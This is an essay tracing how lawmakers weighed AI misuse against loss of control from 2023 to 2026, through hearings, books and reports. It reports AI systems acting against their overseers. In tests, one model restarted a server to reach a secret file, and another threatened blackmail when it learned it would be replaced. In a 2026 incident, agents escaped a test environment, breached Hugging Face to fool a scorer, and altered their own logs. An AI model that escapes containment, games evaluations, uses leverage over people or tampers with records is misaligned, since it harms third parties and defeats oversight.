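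Blumenthal also overstated how soon the witnesses expected superhuman AI, saying he thought they all agreed it was perhaps a couple of years away. Amodei had given two to three years for biological misuse and expected truly autonomous systems somewhat later, while Bengio answered that it might take a few years or a couple of decades. A senator who applies the date for misuse to superhuman AI will see the threat as more urgent than any of the witnesses did.

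Blumenthal's exchange with Russell is the clearest case of a senator borrowing an author's words. Russell told the subcommittee that Alan Turing's 1951 warning that machines would eventually take control was like an email from aliens announcing their arrival, to which humanity had sent an out-of-office reply. Blumenthal responded that "we have to be back in the office to answer that email". The joke is in *Human Compatible*, and an earlier version is in the 2014 article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek that British MPs quoted. Blumenthal also retold Russell's story, which is in the book too, of the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissing atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, the day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. However, Blumenthal got this material from Russell's testimony, and he already wanted a regulator before Russell spoke.

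He said that experts had called for a pause, but that he did not think one would happen because the industry was in a gold rush. He preferred licences, outside audits and an agency with real powers, and asked Amodei whether the law should require "safety brakes" that could shut a system down.

People who already feared extinction from AI welcomed the hearing. In the introduction to *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a charitable movement that takes such risks seriously, describes setting out to collect a few quotations and finding a surprising number. The Center for AI Policy praised the discussion of existential risk in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023). The account from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, however, puts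 election security first.

### Hawley's few corporations

In July Hawley raised a third fear, telling his colleagues that the true nightmare would be for "one or two or three corporations" to control AI and practically become governments. He questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, which the press had put at $300 million and at least 10%, and about what would happen if Google combined Anthropic's model with its search engine. He then brought up Kenyan contractors who had screened violent and sexual text for OpenAI's chatbot, at average wages between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, covers Big Tech's role, supply chains and jobs moving abroad, and its opening summary does not mention pathogens or rogue machines.

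Hawley feared what the owners of AI would do with machines that obeyed them, as in Tegmark's story of the Omega Team. The AI books are not needed to explain this fear, because he had already made the same complaint about the same companies in *The Tyranny of Big Tech* (2021). His main remedy, a right for Americans to sue AI firms, also came from his earlier dispute with social media companies, which a federal law had shielded from lawsuits over what their users post.

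### Terrorists and unconventional weapons

The next hearings focused even less on AI escaping human control. On 12 September, William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Blumenthal's subcommittee that uncontrollable AGI was science fiction. A week later, a subcommittee on emerging threats held a hearing on misuse, officially recorded in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Advanced Technology* (2023).

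Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire Democrat who chaired the hearing, said that Congress had paid too little attention to catastrophic risks such as AI that helps terrorists develop unconventional weapons. She mentioned a researcher who had told senators the previous week that his team had obtained biological weapon instructions from Meta's AI model for $800 and a few hours' work. Newspapers identified him as Tristan Harris, a former Google designer, and reported that Mark Zuckerberg had answered that such instructions were already online.

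Her three witnesses disagreed about how much AI added to the danger. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, said that some technologies were becoming cheap enough for small groups to use. The American biological weapons programme in the Second World War employed about 4,000 people, whereas Aum Shinrikyo completed many of the same steps in the 1990s with a handful of trained scientists. In 2016 the Islamic State flew more than 300 drone missions in one month around Mosul, with drones that typically cost $650. Jeff Alstott, of the research organisation RAND, said that existing AI could already assist a biological attack, and that without safeguards one person would eventually be able to start a pandemic that killed millions. He wanted companies to report any cluster of more than 10,000 advanced chips, and he wanted DNA firms to screen their orders. Dewey Murdick, who ran Georgetown University's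 Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thought the information needed for an attack was already easy to find and that other measures, including DNA screening, mattered more.

Alstott said RAND was testing this by comparing teams that planned an attack with and without AI. In January 2024, RAND reported no significant difference between the plans. This supported Murdick's view of the 2023 models, but it could not settle Alstott's claim about later ones.

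Mitt Romney, the senior Republican, said the hearing had underscored "the fright that exists in my soul". He also said he had understood about half of the recommendations and that senators his age could barely use their smartphones. He proposed putting one person or agency in charge.

Hassan wanted Congress eventually to require that all AI hardware run only "fundamentally safe systems". Russell had ended his written testimony eight weeks earlier with almost the same idea, computers that refuse to run any program that cannot show it is safe, and Tegmark had co-written a paper along similar lines that month. Few people were proposing this, so Hassan or her staff had probably got the idea from one of them, though she named no source. Russell meant it as a defence against people who deliberately deploy unsafe AI, and so against misuse that leads to loss of control. Murdick told Hassan that he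 knew of no clear way to build such a safeguard.

The misuse argument reached these hearings more directly through witnesses than through any bestseller. Amodei, Allen and Helen Toner, who testified in 2024, had all co-written the 2018 report on malicious use.

### Schumer's forum on "doomsday scenarios"

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, held nine closed AI forums in autumn 2023. The eighth, on 6 December, was called "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", and its guests included Russell and Malo Bourgon, the head of Yudkowsky's institute. Guests published written statements, but there is no public record of how the senators answered.

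Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, was among the sceptics. In *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, Omaar (2023) begins with Hogarth's "God-like AI" and sorts the ways it might end in disaster into accidents, misuse and disruption of the wider world. She then objects to the phrase. Critics of genetic engineering also accused scientists of playing God, and she thinks such language polarises people instead of informing them.

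Her main comparison is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Before physicists switched it on, newspapers raised fears that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, which did not happen. The comparison is weaker than it looks because physicists could point out that cosmic rays had been causing more violent collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years without harm, and nobody has an equivalent argument about superintelligence. Since lawmakers cannot tell which experts are right, Omaar also proposes an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life, that would define AGI, test for it and plan whom to alert if it appeared.

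Hogarth's essay reached senators twice, first in Russell's footnotes as a source of figures and then in Omaar's statement as an example of how not to talk about AI. Neither mention is evidence that it persuaded any of them.

### Leach's three beliefs

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, argues that something other than either danger guided the senators. Rachel Leach studied all six of the Blumenthal subcommittee's hearings, about 15 hours of testimony. She divided the transcripts into statements, mostly about three lines long, and grouped them into themes to find what speakers took for granted about AI. She found three beliefs that industry witnesses voiced and senators took up:

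- **AI will bring enormous benefits.** Altman hoped for tools that would help with climate change and cancer, and Blumenthal spoke of the same two goals.
- **AI is inevitable.** Dally said the genie was out of the bottle, and Booker said nobody could put it back.
- **AI is a contest between nations.** Dally urged senators to preserve America's lead, and Chris Coons of Delaware worried that Chinese systems would spread the values of the Communist Party.

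Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. She gives their total as 21 in one place, but elsewhere writes that "ten of sixteen" were from industry. Her appendix names 21, and the table sorts them by the labels she gives them there.

| Label in the appendix | Witnesses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 | 38% |
| Technology industry and another field | 3 | 14% |
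| Formerly technology industry | 2 | 10% |
| Media companies and trade groups | 3 | 14% |
| Academia only | 3 | 14% |
| Academia, formerly civil society | 1 | 5% |
| Government | 1 | 5% |

Industry supplied between 38% and 62% of the witnesses, depending on who counts as industry. The higher figure matches ten of sixteen witnesses, but it includes William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who criticised the company when he testified in September 2024. He told the senators that nobody knew how to keep AGI under control and that OpenAI's newest model could help experts reproduce a known biological threat.

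The order of events also complicates Leach's account. Booker mentioned the genie in May 2023, four months before Dally did. Blumenthal spoke of curing cancer that same morning, before Altman had spoken. Senators may have got these ideas from companies in private, but the ideas were also commonplace, and Leach's quotations don't show where the senators got them. She quotes typical statements without counting them and has no category for misuse or loss of control, so her study can't show which of the two concerns carried more weight.

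Leach's strongest evidence is Blumenthal's remark about the pause. He believed that development was unstoppable, so he dismissed the pause, the one remedy designed for people who thought alignment would not be ready in time. But Leach goes too far in saying he was unwilling to consider limits on the companies. He asked for licences, audits and an enforcer, which Graham also wanted. Senators seem to have decided they needed a regulator because of the dangers and their regret over social media, while their belief that development was inevitable narrowed what they would let the regulator do. They drew different conclusions from rivalry with China. Hawley used it to argue for cutting Chinese parts out of the supply chain, and Graham for some kind of international control.

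### The House of Lords ranks the dangers

British legislators heard the warning about extinction earlier. In January 2023, two months before the pause letter, the Oxford researcher Michael Cohen told a House of Commons committee that superhuman AI could kill everyone. The committee's interim report that August listed twelve challenges, with the existential challenge last.

In *Large language models and generative AI*, published in February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee separated the dangers that Blumenthal had grouped together. It thought the most immediate security risk was that AI would make existing crimes easier and cheaper, including cyber attacks, terrorism, child abuse imagery and disinformation. It considered larger catastrophes less likely but did not rule them out. It judged that an existential threat would almost certainly not appear within three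 years and was very unlikely to appear within ten. The committee called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned ministers not to let them distract from nearer problems.

The peers' report came three months after Rishi Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that mentioned both misuse and loss of control. The peers thought the government's view of safety was too narrow. Their ranking was a judgement based on testimony, and their ten-year prediction depends on forecasts that experts dispute. They still recommended mandatory tests for the riskiest models and warned that large developers might capture their regulators.

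### Fellows, funders and private meetings

Senators rarely write their own questions, so their advisers can influence what they ask. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*) that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz that has long treated advanced AI as a possible threat to humanity. Omaar cited a 2019 essay by Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, and Dafoe for her third category. Critics told Politico that the fellows steered Congress towards distant dangers and towards licensing rules that would suit the leading companies.

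The reporting shows that fellows had access, but not that any of them wrote a particular question or changed a senator's mind. Fellows also work for the office that takes them on. Open Philanthropy had given large grants to both RAND and CSET, yet Alstott and Murdick contradicted each other in front of Hassan. Funders can influence which subjects have experts available without dictating what the experts say.

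That December, Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting another group of fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Company executives also met lawmakers directly. Altman dined with about 60 members of the House the night before he testified. At the May hearing, Blumenthal thanked him and Montgomery for meeting senators privately and "helping to guide what we're going to do". In July, Blumenthal mentioned a conversation with Amodei about testing models for biological dangers. These private meetings are the only channel outside the hearings that a senator acknowledged on the record.

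## 2025: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, its critics and Congress

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025, two and a half years after Yudkowsky called in TIME for a worldwide halt to AI development. They wrote it to explain his reasoning to readers with no technical background. Several other books that year dismissed the danger or blamed AI companies, and Congress mostly discussed how the United States could build AI faster than China.

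### Grown, with goals nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how companies train AI models. A training program repeatedly adjusts the billions or trillions of numbers in a model to make its answers slightly better each time. Engineers understand this process but can explain very little of what the finished numbers do. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore describe AI systems as grown rather than designed, and conclude that nobody can write a goal directly into one.

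They then argue that training produces systems that behave as if they want things. In 2024 OpenAI tested whether its model o1 could break into a server and read a secret file. The testers had mistakenly left the server off. The model found an opening in the testers' own system, started the server and made it return the file. Nobody had taught it to do this. Training on hard problems had rewarded it for persisting toward an outcome, which looks much like wanting that outcome.

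Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to explain what an AI system will want. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, so people enjoy sweetness. Once people learned chemistry, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Similarly, many inner goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, and the differences appear only when the system gains new options. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to end up with strange goals that don't include people. Like Bostrom's paperclip machine, it would still have uses for the matter and energy that people need.

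Yudkowsky and Soares think people would lose the resulting conflict with AI, though nobody can predict how. In the same way, a chess player can be sure of losing to the best program without predicting any of its moves. The middle of the book tells one possible story, in which a model called Sable escapes from its company and eventually uses an engineered virus against humanity. The last step in their argument is that engineers get only one attempt, because they learn from systems too weak to win, and those lessons have to work the first time on a system that could.

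### Why it would hardly matter who builds it

Yudkowsky had already argued in TIME that if nobody can control a superintelligence, nobody can misuse one either. By this reasoning, restricting powerful AI to a few trusted people would achieve nothing, even if they worked for an American company with good intentions.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that binds every country. Governments would gather advanced chips in places that inspectors can monitor. The limit for anyone outside the system could be as low as about eight of the best chips of 2024. Governments would also ban research that makes training cheaper. Such a treaty would also stop terrorists from getting stronger models, but it would do little about the models they can already download.

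The conclusion about misuse holds only if control is almost certain to fail. Someone who thinks developers have an even chance of keeping control has to care who those developers are, because the AI may do what they want.

### Sales, reviews and objections

The book reached seventh place on the New York Times list for print and e-book non-fiction and eighth for hardcovers, according to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. The Times list measures short-term sales, and Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, had asked supporters to order early. MIRI also offered help to reading groups in its release-day post, possibly including free copies. The New Yorker and the Guardian named the book among the best of the year, according to the publisher's description on Apple Books. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares hoped the book might blow open the "Overton window", the range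 of policies that politicians can discuss without seeming extreme.

Reviewers disagreed even about the writing. The Guardian's reviewer found it clear, while Stephen Marche, in the New York Times, compared it to a Scientology manual. The more serious objections were to different steps of the argument.

Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who also worries about AI, rejected the comparison with evolution. He argued that developers can inspect, test and retrain a model, whereas natural selection offered no way to inspect a brain or change course as people moved towards sucralose. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers can correct only the faults they find, and that a system clever enough to recognise a test has reason to pass it.

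Clara Collier, who edits the magazine Asterisk, thought the argument needed a sudden jump in ability that the book does not establish. If progress is gradual, engineers can learn from many small failures. Max Harms, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, answered that even gradual progress must at some point produce the first system able to overpower humanity. They disagree about how closely that system will resemble earlier ones, which experiments on weaker systems cannot fully settle.

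Others doubt that superintelligence is coming at all. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to give a date but call the outcome an easy prediction. They compare it to knowing that an ice cube will melt in hot water, which doesn't require tracking each molecule. The comparison makes their argument look stronger than it is, because physicists understand melting far better than anyone understands what goals a machine will acquire.

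### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. In April 2025 he and four co-writers published *AI 2027*, an online scenario told month by month. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, they give rival governments a large part in the disaster.

In their story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its own research. Chinese spies steal one model's weights, which convinces US officials that slowing down is too risky. Later in 2027, researchers find evidence that a newer model, Agent-4, is deceiving them and plans to build a successor loyal to itself. A small committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

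The story then splits into two endings. If the committee presses on for fear of China, it loses control of the American system, which makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart and kills humanity with biological weapons. If the committee slows down, researchers build replacements whose reasoning people can read. Humans keep control, but it belongs to a handful of people whom nobody elected to run the world, which raises the question of who might abuse that power.

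Vice-President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if the danger became clear, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. His answer is close to the reasoning that leads the scenario's fictional committee to press on.

### The books that blamed companies and hype

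*AI Snake Oil* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is mainly about AI products that do not work as advertised. In one case, a model trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because they had survived more often, but they had done so because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. Narayanan and Kapoor are most sceptical of software that claims to predict what a person will do, such as commit a crime. On existential risk, they worry more about people using AI than about AI itself, and recommend strengthening the defences of whatever those people might attack.

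Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who used to work at Google, went further in *The AI Con* (2025). They treat "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term for many kinds of automation, and argue that people who fear superintelligence advertise AI products as effectively as people who promise it. They recommend ridicule, labour organising and refusal to use the tools. If machines became very capable, their dismissal of loss of control would no longer hold, though their complaints about working conditions and theft of creative work still would.

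The journalist Karen Hao based *Empire of AI* (2025) on interviews with about 260 people, many of them at OpenAI. She compares AI companies to colonial empires that take data, labour, water and land. She also describes how fear of dangerous AI helped drive OpenAI's race, because its leaders believed they had to build AGI before someone worse did. Her figure for the water use of a planned data centre in Chile was about a thousand times too high because of a mix-up over units, and she corrected it. The error weakens her environmental case but does not affect her reporting on OpenAI.

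In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science writer trained in astrophysics, describes superintelligence, Mars colonies and digital immortality as fantasies that let billionaires ignore present problems. Yudkowsky appears in the book as one of the believers. Becker later reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for *The Atlantic* and argued that it helps AI companies by exaggerating their power.

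All four books hold people responsible, but only *AI Snake Oil* gives much attention to criminals or terrorists. The others mostly cover what companies do openly and legally.

### Misuse and misalignment as ordinary problems

Narayanan and Kapoor developed their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge.

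They expect slow change because a new method has to become a product, and organisations then have to change how they work to use it. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and it missed two-thirds of cases. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help detect sepsis early.

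In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can make a model refuse all harmful work, because a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster. They would put most defences against misuse elsewhere, such as in email filters. They consider catastrophic misalignment much more speculative than misuse, and argue that a machine that took every instruction as literally as the paperclip maximiser would fail in minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important one. They expect companies to contain the remaining risk with monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs.

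Their general policy is resilience, meaning defences spread across society so that no single failure is disastrous. In a later essay for the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they warn that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into harsher measures, such as restricting who can have powerful AI. They call such restrictions brittle because they depend on a single choke point.

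*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that AI can differ from earlier technologies even if its effects are gradual at first. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that the paperclip reply misses their point, since they fear a system that understands instructions perfectly and does not care about them. Resilience also works better against attackers of roughly human ability than against superhuman ones. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect human institutions to set the pace, but they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research.

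### Altman returns to the Senate

Discussion of AI in Washington seems to have moved a long way between 2023 and Sam Altman's testimony on 8 May 2025. Donald Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January. Ted Cruz, who now chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, called the hearing to examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could help the United States dominate AI.

In 2023 Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models. In 2025 Cruz asked him how harmful it would be to require European-style government approval in advance. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, *Winning the AI Race* (2025). The two answers are not exact opposites, because Cruz had described a heavy-handed system and Altman's old proposal covered only the strongest models, but a licence is still approval in advance. When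 Maria Cantwell asked whether the industry needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to support standards, the three other witnesses said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful" (*Senator Cantwell Q&A*).

Altman recalled in his written statement that Greg Brockman had told Cruz in 2016 that AGI was 10 to 100 years away. OpenAI now expected it before the end of Trump's term, so Altman was asking for lighter rules while predicting that AGI would arrive sooner.

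In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted almost no mentions of catastrophic risk and none of existential risk. *Winning the AI Race* (2025), a summary of the hearing by the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group, lists deepfakes and hostile uses of AI among the subjects, but not loss of control. Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana joked about the *Terminator* films before asking each witness for five words on how to win the race.

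### The Matrix in a hearing about China

On 25 June the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing, transcribed as *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, played a film clip that he introduced as *The Matrix* and described as the last humans fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". Within a few sentences he had moved from loss of control to misuse, warning that China wanted to dominate AGI and would use it to watch and suppress Americans. He announced a bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values.

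Two of the three witnesses distinguished the two dangers more carefully. Jack Clark of Anthropic said that people could misuse AI systems and that the systems could also do things their creators did not intend. To illustrate the second danger, he described an experiment in which the company's model Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional firm. The model read emails suggesting that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs it threatened to reveal the affair. Clark stressed that the scenario was extreme and that nobody had seen such behaviour in real use. The result partly supports both sides of the argument over evolution, because the model acted as nobody intended but its developers found out in a test.

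Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official lobbying for the AI Policy Network, described two races, the familiar contest with China for wealth and military power and a race of "humanity against time" to avoid losing control of superintelligence. He asked Congress for a classified programme to test whether models could escape control or be used as weapons, and for limited talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close.

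Fourteen members spoke, and four of them, including Krishnamoorthi, raised the possibility of AI acting against its makers. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether his computer might use his banking data against him. Clark told him not to worry, because companies publish their safety research. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn said. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that conduct AI research. Clark answered that nobody would want a system to design its own successor if it occasionally resorts to blackmail.

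Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, came closest to Yudkowsky and Soares's view. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their AI systems, and whether any country that did so, including the United States, could create an independent power that everyone would have to face. She ran out of time and requested written answers. An hour into the hearing, Ritchie Torres of New York had assumed the opposite, saying that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably set the rules for the rest of the world.

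No member proposed a halt, but the forecaster Peter Wildeford called the discussion the most serious on AGI in the history of Congress. Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, agreed that there were good signs but thought most of the talk was about beating China.

### How typical the June hearing was

Other hearings that year gave loss of control less time. At a House hearing on 21 May, according to Hendrix, Republicans attacked the EU's AI Act and stressed staying ahead of China. On 18 September a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing, *AI at a Crossroads*, on whether the country should have a national strategy or, in the words of its subtitle, "Californication".

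Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, chaired a hearing on 17 September, the day after the book came out. According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), she spoke mostly about competition and the benefits of AI. She also said that some experts expected AGI within a few years while others thought it was decades off, and that the future was too important to leave to chance.

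Mace asked Samuel Hammond, of the Foundation for American Innovation, what worried him most about machines that build their own successors. "That we lose control in some manner," he said, either over the systems themselves or over who has them. Mace responded to the second possibility, talking about hacked power grids and medical records. Hammond also cited the research organisation METR, which measures the tasks AI agents can complete by how long they take people. Within 8 to 14 months, he expected agents to complete tasks that take a person an eight-hour day. METR put public models at up to 27 hours in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026).

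Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution said she was much more sceptical of AGI and existential threats. Her written testimony focuses on voice-cloning scams, job losses and biased software, including a tool for screening reports of child neglect that flagged black families disproportionately. Shontel Brown, the senior Democrat, raised the same subjects. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, asked two of the three witnesses when the singularity would come and soon moved on to the acreage of solar panels.

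None of the opening statements mentioned the book. Staff sent members the subcommittee's hearing memo on 12 September, four days before the book was published, so the book did not prompt the hearing.

### Did the book reach lawmakers?

The book's website has a page called *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* that collects 14 statements by politicians. Yudkowsky and Soares offer them as signs that officials are beginning to recognize the threat, but do not claim that the book persuaded anyone. The table gives the dates of eight statements that are easy to identify.

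| Speaker | Date | Subject of the remark |
|---|---|---|
| António Guterres, UN secretary-general | June 2023 | Developers' own warnings of an existential threat |
| Chuck Schumer | December 2023 | "Doomsday scenarios", at his closed forum |
| Richard Blumenthal | September 2024 | AGI that deceives people, at his subcommittee's hearing |
| Marjorie Taylor Greene | June 2025 | "Skynet", against a ten-year bar on state AI laws |
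| Raja Krishnamoorthi | 25 June 2025 | Testing AGI for safety before release |
| Jill Tokuda | 25 June 2025 | Loss of control by any country |
| Bernie Sanders | Summer 2025 | Experts' fear that people will lose control |
| Nancy Mace | 17 September 2025 | Uncertainty about when AGI will come |

Seven of the eight quotations date from before publication, and Mace's is from the day after. Some of the excerpts also leave out where the speaker got the idea. In hers, Tokuda begins by calling superintelligence one of the largest existential threats, but at the hearing she credited that point to Beall's testimony. Greene's main complaint was that Congress was taking power from the states.

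Krishnamoorthi's statement leads back to a different 2025 book, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*. He displayed a remark by OpenAI's chief scientist about building a bunker before releasing AGI, and said that it had been reported the previous month. Hao had reported it in the book and in an excerpt in the Atlantic that May. She told the story to show how strange and religious the company's beliefs had become, but Krishnamoorthi used it as a reason to take the danger seriously.

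The legislation of that autumn is also weak evidence of the book's influence. California's legislature had passed SB 53, which covers the most capable models, before the book came out. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act 13 days after publication, but they had been holding hearings on AI risk since 2023.

Beall came closest to the book's language. He told Moran in June that AI systems "are not really built. They are grown", and called the field alchemy rather than science. Two of the book's chapters are titled "Grown, Not Crafted" and "An Alchemy, Not a Science". He may have seen an early copy, but researchers had described AI in both ways for years.

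## 2026: the Hugging Face breach and the Rogue AI hearing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Most of the year's books and essays about AI danger were already finished. After the breach, legislators could ask about a real event instead of a hypothetical one.

### What people could read

In January, Dario Amodei, the Anthropic chief executive who had warned senators about biological weapons in 2023, published a long essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". He imagines a country of 50 million geniuses in a data centre, each more able than a Nobel laureate, and describes five risks that should worry a national security adviser. One is loss of control, in which the country might act against humanity on its own. Two are misuse, since individuals might use it to kill on a large scale and a government or company might use it to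 seize power. The other two are that it might put people out of work or change the world too fast for anyone to foresee the effects.

Amodei rejects the claim, central to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, that training leads almost inevitably to machines that seek power. He thinks the claim assumes an abstract machine with one goal, whereas real models absorb a mix of humanlike characters from their training text. He still considers this mix dangerous, because a model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction or take a moral idea to an extreme. This would cause harm only if training and inspection failed, and he proposes improving both and requiring developers by law to publish what they find.

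On misuse, Amodei says the main protection so far has been that people who want to kill millions rarely have the skill. His remedies include filters on what models will reveal, limits on chip sales to China, and limits on what democracies may do with AI to their own citizens. He also lists AI companies among those who might seize power. His own company sells the technology he warns about, and in January he thought it unrealistic to stop or substantially slow its development.

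In *Obsolete*, the journalist Garrison Lovely describes a trillion-dollar race to replace human workers and how to stop it. He refuses to choose between present harms and existential threats, and he blames the harm on AI companies that no outsider can force to stop. On 10 September he wrote in the Guardian that people had begun to lose control of AI and should shut it down. Yudkowsky proposes a similar remedy, but Lovely's argument is about labour and capital, and terrorists play little part in it.

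Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, wrote *The AGI Chronicles* about the race to build AGI. He is a minor figure in that story, because in February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife. In accounts of a race, rivalry causes the harm, since companies don't hold back when they expect competitors to press on. Readers can more easily find a cause than a remedy in this kind of reporting, and it suits loss of control better than misuse by criminals.

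In *Prophecy*, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz criticizes forecasting itself. She argues that a prediction about a person often works as an order. If a bank refuses a loan because it predicts the applicant will default, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. She holds the people who make predictions responsible for the harm, which happens when others stop contesting them. Her remedy is to distrust forecasts about human lives and protect people's freedom to defy them. She is not mainly concerned with misuse or loss of control, but her argument bears on both, since warnings of catastrophe are forecasts, as are the industry's promises that superintelligence is inevitable.

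Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, published a list of alternatives to doomsaying in November, too late to affect the year's main hearing. In her 2024 book *The AI Mirror* she had argued that AI systems reflect the human past recorded in their data. On that view, harm comes when people lose confidence in their own judgement and let the reflection decide their future, and the remedy is to recover that confidence. She gives more space to this danger than to criminals or rebellious machines.

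### Ten thousand agents and a test they could not pass

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of security puzzles called ExploitGym. The experts who wrote the puzzles suspected that nobody could solve a few of the hardest ones. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable research prototype. It had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

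The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment. About 1,200 of them turned an internal file-sharing system into a message board and exchanged about 70,000 messages. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from the hardest 22%. The agents soon found a way to produce answers without solving the puzzles as intended, but the automatic scorer might still reject those answers. About 700 agents then helped break into Hugging Face, a website where developers store and share AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. They also tampered with the records of their own actions.

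The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether its own data had leaked. After an internal alarm on 19 July, OpenAI's staff traced the attack to the company's own agents, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July.

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study what had happened. It gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and METR praised this as a precedent. But the two groups could examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The events behind the breach went back to May, and the agents had also breached OpenAI's own systems, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) adds that the agents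 had hijacked a German wiki for two months, and that six research groups believed the agents had passed messages through at least ten other sites. OpenAI's 37-page report left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents.

That omission matters to anyone judging how far the agents strayed. A sceptic can say that OpenAI told models with weakened safeguards to hack and that they hacked the wrong target, but the concealment is harder to explain, because a system that had only misunderstood the boundary would have no reason to alter logs. The breach fits the argument that Yudkowsky and Soares had drawn from OpenAI's o1, which showed the same persistence on a smaller scale. It also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary monitoring would contain such systems, since OpenAI's monitoring was poor and the company has since tightened it.

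Nineteen House Democrats wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson on 10 August to ask for hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. In their letter, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) cited the OpenAI breach and three cases in which Anthropic's models had left a test environment and hacked another organisation. Anthropic had failed to notice these cases for months. They called the incidents a possible "canary in the coal mine". They also discussed unemployment in a separate paragraph, but did not mention any books.

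### Coxon resigns

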